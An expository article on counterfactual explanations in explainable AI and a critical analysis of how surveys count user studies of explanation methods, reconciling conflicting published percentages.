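# User studies and comparative testing of explanation methods in explainable AI

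## Counterfactual explanations and the ways of testing them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to help people understand how a model behaves and why it produces its outputs. These people may be the model's developers, professionals who work with it, or members of the public whose applications it decides. Some researchers build models simple enough to read. Others leave the model unchanged and apply an explanation method, an algorithm that explains the model's outputs, usually after training. One popular family of these methods produces counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the output. By 2021 researchers had published at least a hundred such methods but had tested only a minority of them on people.

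Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns $30,000 a year and has spent one year in her job. A feature-importance explanation would rank income as the input that counted most against her, followed by length of employment. A case-based explanation would point to a similar past applicant whom the bank also refused. A counterfactual explanation would read: "If you earned $5,000 more, you would have got the loan." She learns only from the counterfactual how much income would have been enough. US credit law already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but the reasons can be very uninformative. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a notice may name "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

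### How a method finds a counterfactual

Much of the later work starts from a formulation by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. To train a model, a developer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data until the output changes. For a person with data x and a wanted output y′, they look for the altered data x′ that solve

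min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the trained model. The first term is the squared gap between the model's output for the altered data x′ and the wanted output y′, so it is zero when the two outputs match. The second term, d, is the distance between the altered data and the original. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, one finds a small change that works by solving for x′, then raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to y′.

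Everything then hangs on d, because somebody has to decide how many dollars equal a month. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the typical gap between a person's value and the median value in the dataset. Dividing by it makes a feature that varies a lot between people cheap to change. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to yield answers that alter only a few features.

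### One refusal, many counterfactuals

Suppose the bank's model approves anyone whose income, plus $10,000 for each year in the current job, comes to at least $45,000. The applicant's total is $40,000. She would have got the loan with $5,000 more income, with six more months in the job (Barocas and colleagues use the same pair of alternatives), with $2,500 and three months, or with any other combination that adds $5,000 to her total. All of these counterfactuals are true of the model, but which one is nearest depends on the other people in the dataset. The table gives the distance of three counterfactuals under the formula above, for two banks that use the same approval rule but have different customers. The MAD for time in the job is one year at both banks.

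| Change | Bank where the MAD of income is $5,000 | Bank where the MAD of income is $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more income | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Six more months in the job | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $2,500 more and three more months | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The method would advise her to wait at one bank and to earn more at the other. The advice also changes if squared differences replace the absolute ones. At the bank with the narrower spread of incomes, the nearest counterfactual then has her earning $1,000 more and waiting about five months.

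Barocas and colleagues object that a scale taken from the training data is unrelated to the money, effort or time an applicant needs to make a change. They add that changing one feature can change others. If the applicant earns the extra $5,000 by changing employer, her time in the job drops to zero and the model rejects her again. If she waits for a raise, her time in the job increases, so a smaller raise is enough.

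The choice of distance also affects counterfactuals for models trained on real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for input changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual included an impossible grade average of −1.6. With MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

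There are many counterfactual methods because a designer can change how distance is measured, forbid changes to certain features, require the altered data to resemble real people, or offer several counterfactuals instead of one. Mark Keane and Barry Smyth, in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020), build theirs from past cases. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the "closest alternative input" is only one of several possible types of counterfactual, yet nearly all existing methods fall within a single family. These methods therefore serve much the same purpose, and anyone who wants to use one has to choose among them.

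People seem to choose explanation methods with little evidence to guide them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods of all kinds. About 53% said they chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. About 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge.

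### Why counterfactuals became popular

The technical argument for counterfactual explanations is that nobody has to look inside the model, so developers can make it as complex as they like, firms can keep it secret, and software can generate an explanation for every decision. Searching for a counterfactual also takes little computation, since standard optimisation techniques work on modern networks. But Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use essentially the same search to fool image classifiers, changing the label with an alteration too small for a person to notice. An algorithm can therefore solve the optimisation problem very well and still return a counterfactual that explains nothing to anybody.

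The psychological case for counterfactual explanations draws heavily on Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Miller argues that people ask for contrastive explanations (why this outcome rather than that one?) and that a complete causal account is too much for them to take in. Psychologists have also found that people spontaneously imagine alternatives to past events, especially after bad or unexpected results.

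People will not necessarily understand whatever counterfactual an algorithm computes. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), by Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues, reports that XAI researchers commonly assumed they would, and often discounted the need for user evaluations as a result. The paper also notes that when people mentally undo an event, they tend to change something recent, exceptional or under somebody's control. A distance function does not pick out such features. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also warned that not all counterfactuals are equally helpful.

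*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which identify a minimal change to the input. The distinction blurs for a yes-or-no loan decision but remains clear for a choice among several diagnoses, where Miller's evidence supports counterfactuals less directly.

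The legal argument for counterfactual explanations began with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Wachter and colleagues held that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but proposed that organisations give counterfactuals anyway, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the GDPR. The case concerned a customer in Austria whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that handing over a complex formula would not satisfy this right, and added that a national court could accept information on how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

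The CJEU's ruling comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, though it permits them rather than requiring them. The legal commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people contesting automated decisions, partly because the Court excluded the disclosure of in-depth technical information. The Court does require the explanation to be concise and intelligible, and the only way to learn whether applicants find a method's output intelligible is to ask or test them.

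### Five properties of a counterfactual

Researchers usually describe the quality of a counterfactual using a few properties. Validity means that the proposed change moves the model's output to the desired one. If the applicant's file with $5,000 added still produces a refusal, the counterfactual is invalid. Proximity is how close the altered data are to the original on a chosen distance measure, and the two banks above show how much depends on which measure is chosen. Sparsity is how few features the counterfactual changes, so "$5,000 more" is sparser than "$2,500 more and three more months".

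In the everyday sense, a counterfactual is plausible if people find it believable, but psychologists and philosophers differ on what that involves. Kuhl and colleagues cite Kahneman and Tversky, for whom a plausible alternative is one that is easy to imagine, and David Lewis, for whom it comes from a world minimally different from ours. Many computer scientists instead call a counterfactual plausible if the altered data resemble the training data. A counterfactual can meet that definition without being believable. For example, if a bank has many customers who earn $300,000, a counterfactual that gives a loan applicant that salary would resemble the training data, but she could still find it absurd.

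Coverage is a property of a method, the share of cases for which it produces an acceptable counterfactual. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran a published method on three datasets, and it often failed even when validity was the only requirement. It found a valid counterfactual for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms that a model had classed as edible or poisonous, and for 25 of 60 heart-disease cases. An average quality score over the successes would not show that more than half of these cases got no explanation.

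### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out the usual classification of tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish three levels, which differ in who takes part and what the participants do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. The users are typically domain experts, such as doctors making diagnoses, who do the exact task or a shortened or partial version of it. Researchers measure success at the task, for instance errors caught, and an important baseline is how well explanations written by humans help with the same task. The users need not be experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a homework-hint system judged by students' later test results, and in consumer credit the person with the real task is the refused applicant.

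Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified version of the real task, which costs less and allows more participants. A researcher might show pairs of explanations and ask which is better, or show an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output. In a variant that suits counterfactuals well, participants see the input, the output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to get a different output. These tasks measure different things, since a person may prefer an explanation that does not help her predict the model's output.

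Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a calculated score, such as sparsity, as a proxy for quality and involves no human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy, but they also accept it when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. A researcher who counts sparser explanations as an improvement assumes that someone has already shown sparsity to be good. Doshi-Velez and Kim's general rule is that the claim should match the type of evaluation.

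### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Several questions need separate experiments before a paper can conclude that its method gives users better explanations. It isn't enough to cite Miller on how people think and report that the method changes fewer features than a rival's.

1. Does any explanation of this kind help? Researchers can write counterfactuals by hand, show them to one group, and compare that group with a no-explanation control, a group that sees only the model's decisions.
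2. Does this method help? Participants now have to see what the algorithm actually produced, including its failures and its odder suggestions, again with a no-explanation control beside them.
3. Does this method help more than that one? This calls for a comparative user study, in which participants work with the outputs of two or more methods on comparable cases and the same task.
4. Does this method score better than that one? A computational comparison settles this without participants.

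Evidence that answers one question about counterfactual explanations seldom answers another. Applicants may do well with a hand-written explanation such as "if you earned $5,000 more", but existing algorithms may be unable to produce that sentence for their case. Two methods may each beat a no-explanation control in separate experiments, but if the tasks and participants differed, the results don't show which method is better. A higher computed score predicts more help for people only if someone has shown that the score tracks what people do or judge, and Liedeker and colleagues found that common scores matched human ratings only weakly. If a user study compares methods but has no control group, the winning method may still help applicants less than the decision alone would have.

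## What Keane and colleagues counted in 100 counterfactual methods

Much of what XAI researchers write about the shortage of user studies goes back to one survey, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021). It reviewed 100 counterfactual methods for evidence that their explanations worked, especially for people. A quarter of the papers that proposed a method also included a test of it on users, and seven of the 100 included a comparative user study.

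Keane and colleagues took 52 of the methods from two earlier reviews and added 48 papers that neither review had cited. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) and *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) both sort methods by technical properties, such as which kinds of model a method can explain and whether it can keep a feature like age fixed.

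Keane and colleagues report some counts out of all 117 papers on counterfactual explanation in the survey, and others out of the 100 that propose a method. They don't describe the other 17, which presumably include experiments on counterfactuals by researchers who didn't propose a method.

| What the paper reported | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any user study | 36 of 117 papers | 31% |
| A user study of the method it proposed | 25 of 100 method papers | 25% |
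| A comparative user study | 7 of 100 method papers | 7% |
| Results on coverage | 22 of 100 method papers | 22% |
| Any comparison of methods, with or without users | 40 of 100 method papers | 40% |

### The five deficits

Keane and colleagues group their criticisms into five deficits. The first is the neglect of users, which they call the "original sin" of XAI research. Fewer than a third of the papers reported a user study, and 11 of the 36 that did were not testing a method of their own. Many user studies only asked whether counterfactuals help people more than no explanation at all. Keane and colleagues also say that many studies had too few participants, unsuitable statistics or designs that nobody could reproduce, but they don't say how many. They add that the share of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew. Most of the studies found counterfactuals useful, although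 some found that they took more mental effort and did not always beat other explanations.

The next deficit concerns plausibility. Designers generally claim that people will find their method's explanations plausible, but they define plausibility differently. It can mean resemblance to the training data, closeness to the original case, changes to the right features (such as ones a person can act on), or the use of real cases from the data. Designers mostly relied on intuition and backed it with a score based on their own definition. For example, someone who takes "plausible" to mean "similar to the training data" builds a method that stays near the training data, then measures how near it stays. Keane and colleagues mention this circularity only in a footnote, but it matters a good deal because the score would be just as high if people found every explanation absurd.

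Keane and colleagues say more about proximity. They knew of no study showing that people find closer counterfactuals more plausible, or which distance measure best matches people's own sense of closeness. It is also unclear how close a counterfactual needs to be. In one of their examples, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but makes no sense to a buyer. Another example uses an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Its nearest unlike neighbour, the closest real case in the dataset with a different outcome, was at a distance of 38.29. Wachter and colleagues' method produced a counterfactual about ten times closer, at 3.88, which also changed less of the recording. But it had a spike that made it out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either counterfactual plausible.

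Claims about which features explanations should use had no better support. Researchers had not measured how much it matters to people whether they can change a feature or whether it causally affects the outcome, though most people would agree that a bank shouldn't advise an applicant to be younger. Keane and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that left out sensitive features, such as race and gender, misled people into trusting a model more.

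Sparsity is the third deficit. Nearly everyone agrees that a good counterfactual changes few features. An explanation that two more rooms and a bigger garden would double a house's price is easier to take in than one that also lists changes to the bathroom, hall and garage. But most designers didn't say how many changes count as few, and those who did gave numbers ranging from one or two to between eight and 30. The experiments that had shown a general benefit from counterfactuals changed only one feature at a time, so they don't show how many changes are best. A group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests and found that people liked counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one. If that result holds more widely, a method that always minimizes the number of changes will often give people fewer than they want. Keane and colleagues expect the best number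 to differ between tabular data, text and images.

Only 22 of the 100 papers reported anything on coverage, the fourth deficit, and they defined it in different ways. Some researchers count a method's failures, such as out-of-distribution counterfactuals, which according to one study made up as much as 36% of some methods' output. Such counts give little indication of how many of the remaining counterfactuals are good. Keane and Smyth had tried to count the good ones directly, by accepting any counterfactual that changes at most two features. If a bank has records of 1,000 past applicants, and 400 of them have a counterpart who got the opposite decision and differs in at most two features, coverage is 40%. Keane and colleagues accept that this rule is a stopgap until someone develops a definition backed by psychological evidence. Judging by the Ulm results, the rule would exclude some of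 the three-feature counterfactuals that people liked. Keane and colleagues still want every method tested for coverage, because people tend to turn against algorithms that make mistakes, and a method that sometimes gives bad explanations may lose its users.

The last deficit is the lack of comparative testing. Forty of the 100 method papers compared methods at all, whether by computed scores or with users. Keane and colleagues say that even this count is too high, because it includes papers that tested only variants of their own algorithm. The seven comparative user studies are probably among the 40, in which case the other 33 papers relied on computational comparisons. Keane and colleagues propose four standard scores for such comparisons, to be used alongside experiments with people that check the scores.

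### Where the 21% comes from

Keane and colleagues report in their abstract that 21% of the methods had user tests, but in the body of the paper they count 25 papers out of 100, which is 25%. The 21% figure also appears in the body, right after the total of 117 papers, and 25 out of 117 is 21.4%. They most likely calculated the share of all 117 papers and then, in the abstract, applied it to the 100 methods. The 25% figure is the right one for how often designers tested their own methods, since a paper that proposes no method has none to test.

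The 7% figure has a different problem, which is that Keane and colleagues define it in two ways. They first give it as the share of method papers with a comparative user study. In the summary of the same section, they describe it as the share whose user studies "specifically address the detailed properties of their methods". A study can meet one definition without meeting the other. An experimenter could learn a lot about sparsity by varying the number of changed features within one method, without comparing it to another. A comparative study might also show that users do better with one method but not which property made the difference.

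The 25% covers only tests in the paper that proposed the method, so a later experiment by somebody else would not count. Independent tests probably add little to the total, because the sample contained only 11 other user studies, and Keane and colleagues indicate that many user studies did not involve a particular method.

### How later papers changed the figures

The numbers changed again as other papers quoted them, sometimes with Keane as a co-author. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the share of papers with a user study as "31% (36 out of 127 papers)", but 36 out of 127 is 28%, so 127 is evidently a slip for 117. The paper also uses the 7% in three senses, and only the last fits the original count. In the abstract it is the share of methods tested on users at all, in the introduction it is the share whose designers tested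 the functions they had proposed, and in the literature review it is the share of papers that tested algorithms against each other.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, write that 21% of 117 papers included any user testing. The 21% figure is indeed a share of 117 papers, but the share with any user testing was 31%.

Other researchers have repeated the same misreading, often changing the denominator to 100. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, report that 21% of 100 studies included user evaluations. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the same 21% without a total. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, also report 21% of 100, and they credit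 the phrase "original sin" to Adadi and Berrada, who surveyed XAI as a whole in 2018. The phrase comes from Keane and colleagues, who cite Adadi and Berrada for a statistic in the next sentence, which probably explains the mix-up.

All of these numerical errors make the neglect of users look worse than Keane and colleagues found it to be. The misplaced quotation has a similar effect because it suggests that two separate surveys reached the same conclusion in the same words.

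### Checking the counts

Keane and colleagues do not explain how they found their 48 additional papers. They name no databases, search terms or cut-off date, and give no rules for deciding what counts as a method or a user study. They mention one search, for the phrase "counterfactual explanation" in the abstracts of a preprint archive, which they used to plot a line on a graph of the field's growth. Verma and colleagues describe their procedure in an appendix, in enough detail for another team to repeat the search and check whether it finds the same papers. They began with five papers that other people had recommended, followed up the references, searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for three phrases, and stopped at 31 July 2020.

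The preprint of Keane and colleagues' survey allows a partial check because its bibliography tags the methods and the user studies. Excluding a duplicate and the entries marked as not being about counterfactuals, 36 entries carry the user-study tag, the same number as in the paper. But two of these are also tagged as review articles, one is a 1993 psychology article on how people judge causes, and two appear to be earlier and later versions of the same work on explaining game-playing agents. Without the reviews, the psychology article and one of the two versions, 32 papers remain, or 27% of 117.

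The methods are harder to reconcile, because only about 80 entries carry the method tag. The earlier reviews list as methods at least three more papers that have only the user-study tag, but adding them still leaves the total well short of 100. Some of the 80 are also debatable, including the What-If Tool (an interactive program for probing a model) and a paper by Laugel and colleagues on the dangers of unjustified counterfactuals. Verma and colleagues list both among works that propose no new algorithm for generating counterfactuals.

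Keane and colleagues count 25 papers that tested their own method, but only 13 entries in the bibliography carry both the method tag and the user-study tag. Incomplete tagging explains part of the gap. Of the three such papers they name as examples, one has only the method tag and another has only the user-study tag. The text also names three of the seven comparative user studies, but no tag marks these studies, so readers cannot reconstruct the full list.

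Verma and colleagues state that none of the 39 papers on their list had a user study, yet the list includes the method GRACE, which Keane and colleagues tag as having one. Verma and colleagues cite the 2019 preprint and Keane and colleagues the 2020 conference paper, so the user study may first appear in the later version.

The survey is also limited in scope, because it covers only counterfactual methods and ends in early 2021. For explanation methods of all kinds, *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites a separate survey that put the share with user studies at 20%. Later experiments missing from Keane and colleagues' survey include an online comparison of counterfactual methods with 500 respondents, which Domnich and colleagues mention in their 2024 paper.

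### Which conclusions hold up

The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the main findings on user testing don't depend on them. If there were 80 methods, the 25 papers that tested their own method would make up 31% and the seven comparative user studies 9%. If there were 117, the shares would be 21% and 6%.

The search would have to have missed a great many papers to change these findings. For half of all methods to have had a user test, Keane and colleagues would have to have overlooked 50 more method papers that each tested their own method on users, bringing the total to 75 out of 150. For half to have had a comparative user study, they would have to have overlooked 86 more papers that all contained one. It is safe to conclude that by early 2021 most designers of counterfactual methods had not reported testing them on people, and that very few had compared them with a rival method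 in a user study.

The finding that most methods appeared without any comparison is less secure. Forty papers out of 80 would be half, although the 40 is too high. The complaint about small samples and poor statistics has no count behind it, so it needs other evidence. The criticisms of plausibility and sparsity don't depend on the counts. They would fail only if someone ran the missing experiments and showed, for example, that people find closer counterfactuals more believable.

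The counts don't show that the methods without user studies are bad. Keane and colleagues suggest only that designers may be refining details that no user will ever notice. A method without a user study might serve loan applicants well, but a bank choosing among the 100 in 2021 would have had almost no evidence from users to guide its choice.

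## Why surveys disagree about the share of papers with user studies

Published estimates of the share of XAI papers with a user study run from 0.7% to 59%. Each estimate is the number of papers that tested something on people divided by the number of papers considered. Most of the disagreement comes from which papers researchers include in each count. Keane and colleagues' figures of 31% and 21%, for example, differ only in which user studies are included in the first count.

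Six other surveys cover more than counterfactual explanations. The earliest, *Explainable AI* (2017) by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, was a quick scan of a workshop's reading list. Adadi and Berrada reviewed XAI papers of every kind in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018). *Explainable Agents and Robots* (2019), by Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, reviewed only work on machines that explain their own behaviour. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues took the papers for *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) from twelve large computer science conferences. Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a database of abstracts for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), and reported the lowest share of papers with user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned practitioners and also had a language model answer questions about papers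 from three machine learning conferences.

| Survey | Papers on the bottom | Papers on top | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 research papers from a workshop's reading list | 4 that used data from human behavioural studies | 29% |
| *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* | 381 XAI papers from 2004–2018 | Later authors disagree: papers about evaluation, or papers with an empirical evaluation | 5% |
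| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 papers on agents and robots that explain themselves | Papers with any user study | 59% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers from 2014–2020 that introduce a method | Papers with a user study | about 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract | 128 that a second search found and readers confirmed | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Papers that, according to a language model, claim a user study | 11% |

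### What the older surveys counted

Miller and colleagues took their papers from a list of related work that the organisers of a 2017 XAI workshop had asked people to contribute to. The list had 23 entries, the oldest from 1991. Miller and colleagues excluded a review from cognitive science and five other papers they judged off topic. Of the remaining 17, three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Four of the other 14 used data from human behavioural studies in their evaluations.

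Suh and colleagues wrongly report this result as none out of 23, and wrongly describe the 23 as papers published at the workshop. The count of none may come from a sentence just below the results, where Miller and colleagues write that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken", although their own table lists four papers with human data. The 29% is itself uncertain, because one paper more or less would change it by seven points, and Miller and colleagues call their survey "merely illustrative".

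Anjomshoae and colleagues started with 303 papers and kept 62. They excluded work on interpreting machine learning models and required the robot or agent to communicate its explanation openly, for instance in text, speech or coloured lights. Nearly all of the 62 papers therefore dealt with explanations meant for people, and many came from research on how people work with robots. That probably explains much of the 59% share with user studies. Another 32% of the papers had no evaluation, and 9% used their own measures, calculated without a user study.

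Later papers have quoted these figures as 59% "informal" user studies and 9% thorough evaluations. Anjomshoae and colleagues use neither description. They do complain that many of the user studies covered relatively simple scenarios, but the 9% are not user studies. Not all research on agents has such a high share of papers with user studies. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Wells and Bednarz of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Seventeen of the papers had no user testing, so at most 32% had some.

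The 5% from Adadi and Berrada's review is the hardest figure to interpret. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes it as the share of papers that "explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation of XAI methods", while others cite it as the share that carried out an empirical evaluation. Under Stefanowski's description, the count would leave out a paper that introduces a method and tests it on 50 people, because evaluation is not its focus, but would include a paper entirely about computed scores that involved no users. If that description is correct, the 5% cannot be used to estimate how common user studies were.

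### How a search of abstracts produced 0.7%

Suh and colleagues spent three months with a professional librarian developing two searches of Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. The first search looked for XAI papers, which were those whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word beginning with "explainab", "understandab", "interpretab" or "transparen" right beside "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or one of their abbreviations. After they excluded reviews and non-English papers, 18,254 papers remained.

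The second search repeated the first but also required the title or abstract to contain "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". Only 253 papers matched. Three people scored each of these by hand. They found that 16 were off topic, 109 had not tested their method on people, and 128 had. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%.

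The 0.7% is a lower bound because the calculation counts the other 18,001 papers as having no user study, though nobody read them. The second search can miss papers that have one. Its search words don't include "study", so the phrase "a user study with 200 participants" in an abstract would not produce a match. The search matches "user evaluation" but not "evaluation with users". It also misses abstracts that mention only "participants" or "radiologists", and every paper that describes its user study only in the body.

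Suh and colleagues could have estimated how many user studies they missed by reading a random sample of the 18,001 papers. If they had read 300 and found no user studies, the share among the unread papers would very likely have been below 1%, and if they had found 30, it would have been around 10%. They report no such check, even though the result was far from the 40%, or 30% on a pessimistic view, that Suh had expected, according to an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work.

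In one passage, Suh and colleagues apply the 0.7% to the papers nobody read. They write that fewer than eight in every 1,000 XAI papers that don't explicitly mention humans provide evidence from people. But all 128 papers with such evidence came from the 253 that do mention humans. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory article repeats the claim as fewer than a dozen in about 1,000, and gives the total as 126.

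Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, though they criticise the quality of most of these studies. If all 607 papers were among Suh and colleagues' 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%. The two collections won't overlap completely, and some of the 607 may have tested existing methods, which Suh and colleagues did not set out to count. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain unless the second search missed many user studies. An earlier review, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), analysed 97 papers with human evaluations from a five-year period, but it gives no total of XAI papers, so the share can't be calculated.

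Suh and colleagues anticipate the objection that their search was too narrow. They reply that even if it were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of XAI papers would have tested their work on people. That would still be a poor record for a field that aims to help people understand models, but they give no reason to think the error is at most tenfold. If the true share were 11%, their search would have found about one in 15 user studies, and if it were 20%, about one in 29.

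The search need not have been that bad, though, because the denominator is also too large. A search for "transparent" beside "AI" will pick up papers on law and policy, and a search for "XAI" will pick up any medical study that used an existing explanation method and mentioned it in the abstract. The numerator includes only papers that tested their proposed XAI method on people, while the denominator includes many that probably proposed no method.

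Suh and colleagues try to correct for this by removing from the full 18,254 papers the same fraction that their readers found off topic, 16 out of 253, which leaves the share at about 0.7%. But papers with phrases like "user feedback" in the abstract are a poor sample of the rest. The readers also applied "off topic" mainly to reviews, philosophical arguments and summaries of graduate students' papers. At the conferences Nauta and colleagues examined, only 312 of the 606 papers they collected introduced a method. If the same were true of Suh and colleagues' collection, the denominator would fall to about 9,400 papers, and correcting a tenfold undercount in the numerator would then give 14%. This is only an illustration, but it shows how two plausible corrections could bring the figure close to those of other surveys.

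Suh and colleagues found that about 54% of the 237 on-topic papers from the second search had tested their method on people. This can't be taken as the general rate, because the search looked for phrases like "user evaluation", which are much more likely to appear in an abstract if the paper reports a user study. Suh and colleagues wanted to know what share of the papers that call their method explainable to humans support the claim with evidence. A paper can make that claim without using any of the search phrases, so the share is probably well above 0.7% and well below 54%.

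The scoring was generous. Some of the 128 papers involved only two or three experts, and 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many studies measured little more than whether participants found the output explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse explanation. Counting only informative user studies would give fewer than 128 from the same 253 papers.

### A language model as the reader

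Moshkovitz and colleagues avoided the problem of unread papers by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer questions about every paper in the denominator. They first searched abstracts for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". The model then judged whether each paper was mainly about explainability, and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about those that were. One question was whether the paper claimed to conduct a user study with real humans.

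The answer was yes for 8.6% to 11.4% of the papers, depending on the conference and year. The percentages in the appendix correspond to about 66 papers in total. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the papers as coming from 2023 and 2024, but their ICLR results cover 2024 and 2025.

To check the model's reliability, they drew 25 random pairs of a paper and a question and answered the questions themselves. The model agreed with them on 22 of the 25 (88%). But with 20 questions in the pool, probably only one or two of the pairs were about user studies, so the check provides very little evidence about whether the 11% is accurate.

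Suppose the model was wrong about user studies in 12% of the papers. The true share would be about 23% if every error was a missed user study, and close to zero if nearly all the errors were user studies that didn't exist. The actual error rate is probably lower, because it is easier to tell whether a paper claims a user study than whether it contains, for example, a formal definition of interpretability. The similar results across conferences are only mildly reassuring, since the model could make the same kind of mistake at each one.

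The share also depends on which conferences a survey covers. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same procedure to the 2025 meetings of CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing. The shares were 19% and 20%, nearly twice as high as at the machine learning conferences, but they are based on few papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues identified 79 relevant papers at CVPR and 108 at ACL, but the percentages they report fit totals of 26 and 56, which would mean five user studies at CVPR and 11 at ACL. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they say user studies are more common. Including those would raise the share.

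### Which papers owe a user study

A user study is evidence for a claim about people, so researchers who make no such claim don't need one. However, most of the surveys above don't sort papers by the claims the papers make.

Research on the internal workings of models is the clearest exemption. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that are meant to be useful to somebody, and exempt work whose main purpose is to understand deep learning scientifically. Yet their 617 papers include such work. The model classed 19% of them as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs. Suh and colleagues likewise accept that researchers who use explanations for scientific discovery may not need a broad test on people, because experts can check the discovery directly, but they suspect that these cases are a small minority. One of the ten papers without human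 data in Miller and colleagues' sample was a theoretical analysis of deep networks based on information theory, and it is hard to see what a user study could have added to it.

The exemption depends on a paper's claim, not its topic. Researchers who study a network's internal features to learn how it represents grammar need evidence about the network. If they also present those features as a way for auditors to spot faulty models, they need further evidence that auditors spot more faulty models when using them.

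Some researchers would also exempt new methods from user studies. Miller and colleagues do not ask for human experiments in every paper, and they accept substitutes without participants, especially for early-stage methods. A designer might publish a method one year and a user study of it the next. A survey would then count one paper with a user study and one without, even though the method had been tested. The share of papers with user studies therefore slightly understates the share of methods tested with users, unless few designers publish the second paper.

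Nauta and colleagues collect several stronger objections to user studies. Critics say that online platforms pay participants poorly and that the results can rarely be replicated or compared. Another objection is that people may favour simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that better reflect what the model did. A person who sees a strange explanation can't tell whether the method failed or the model relied on something strange. A designer who claims only that an explanation is faithful to the model should therefore test it against the model. About 56% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined claimed to do so.

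Designers who say their explanations will help people can't use the argument about faithfulness to justify skipping user studies. Stefanowski cites a count in which 97% of the papers reviewed stated that explanations serve users, but most did not include a user study. If those papers are typical, very few designers can use that argument.

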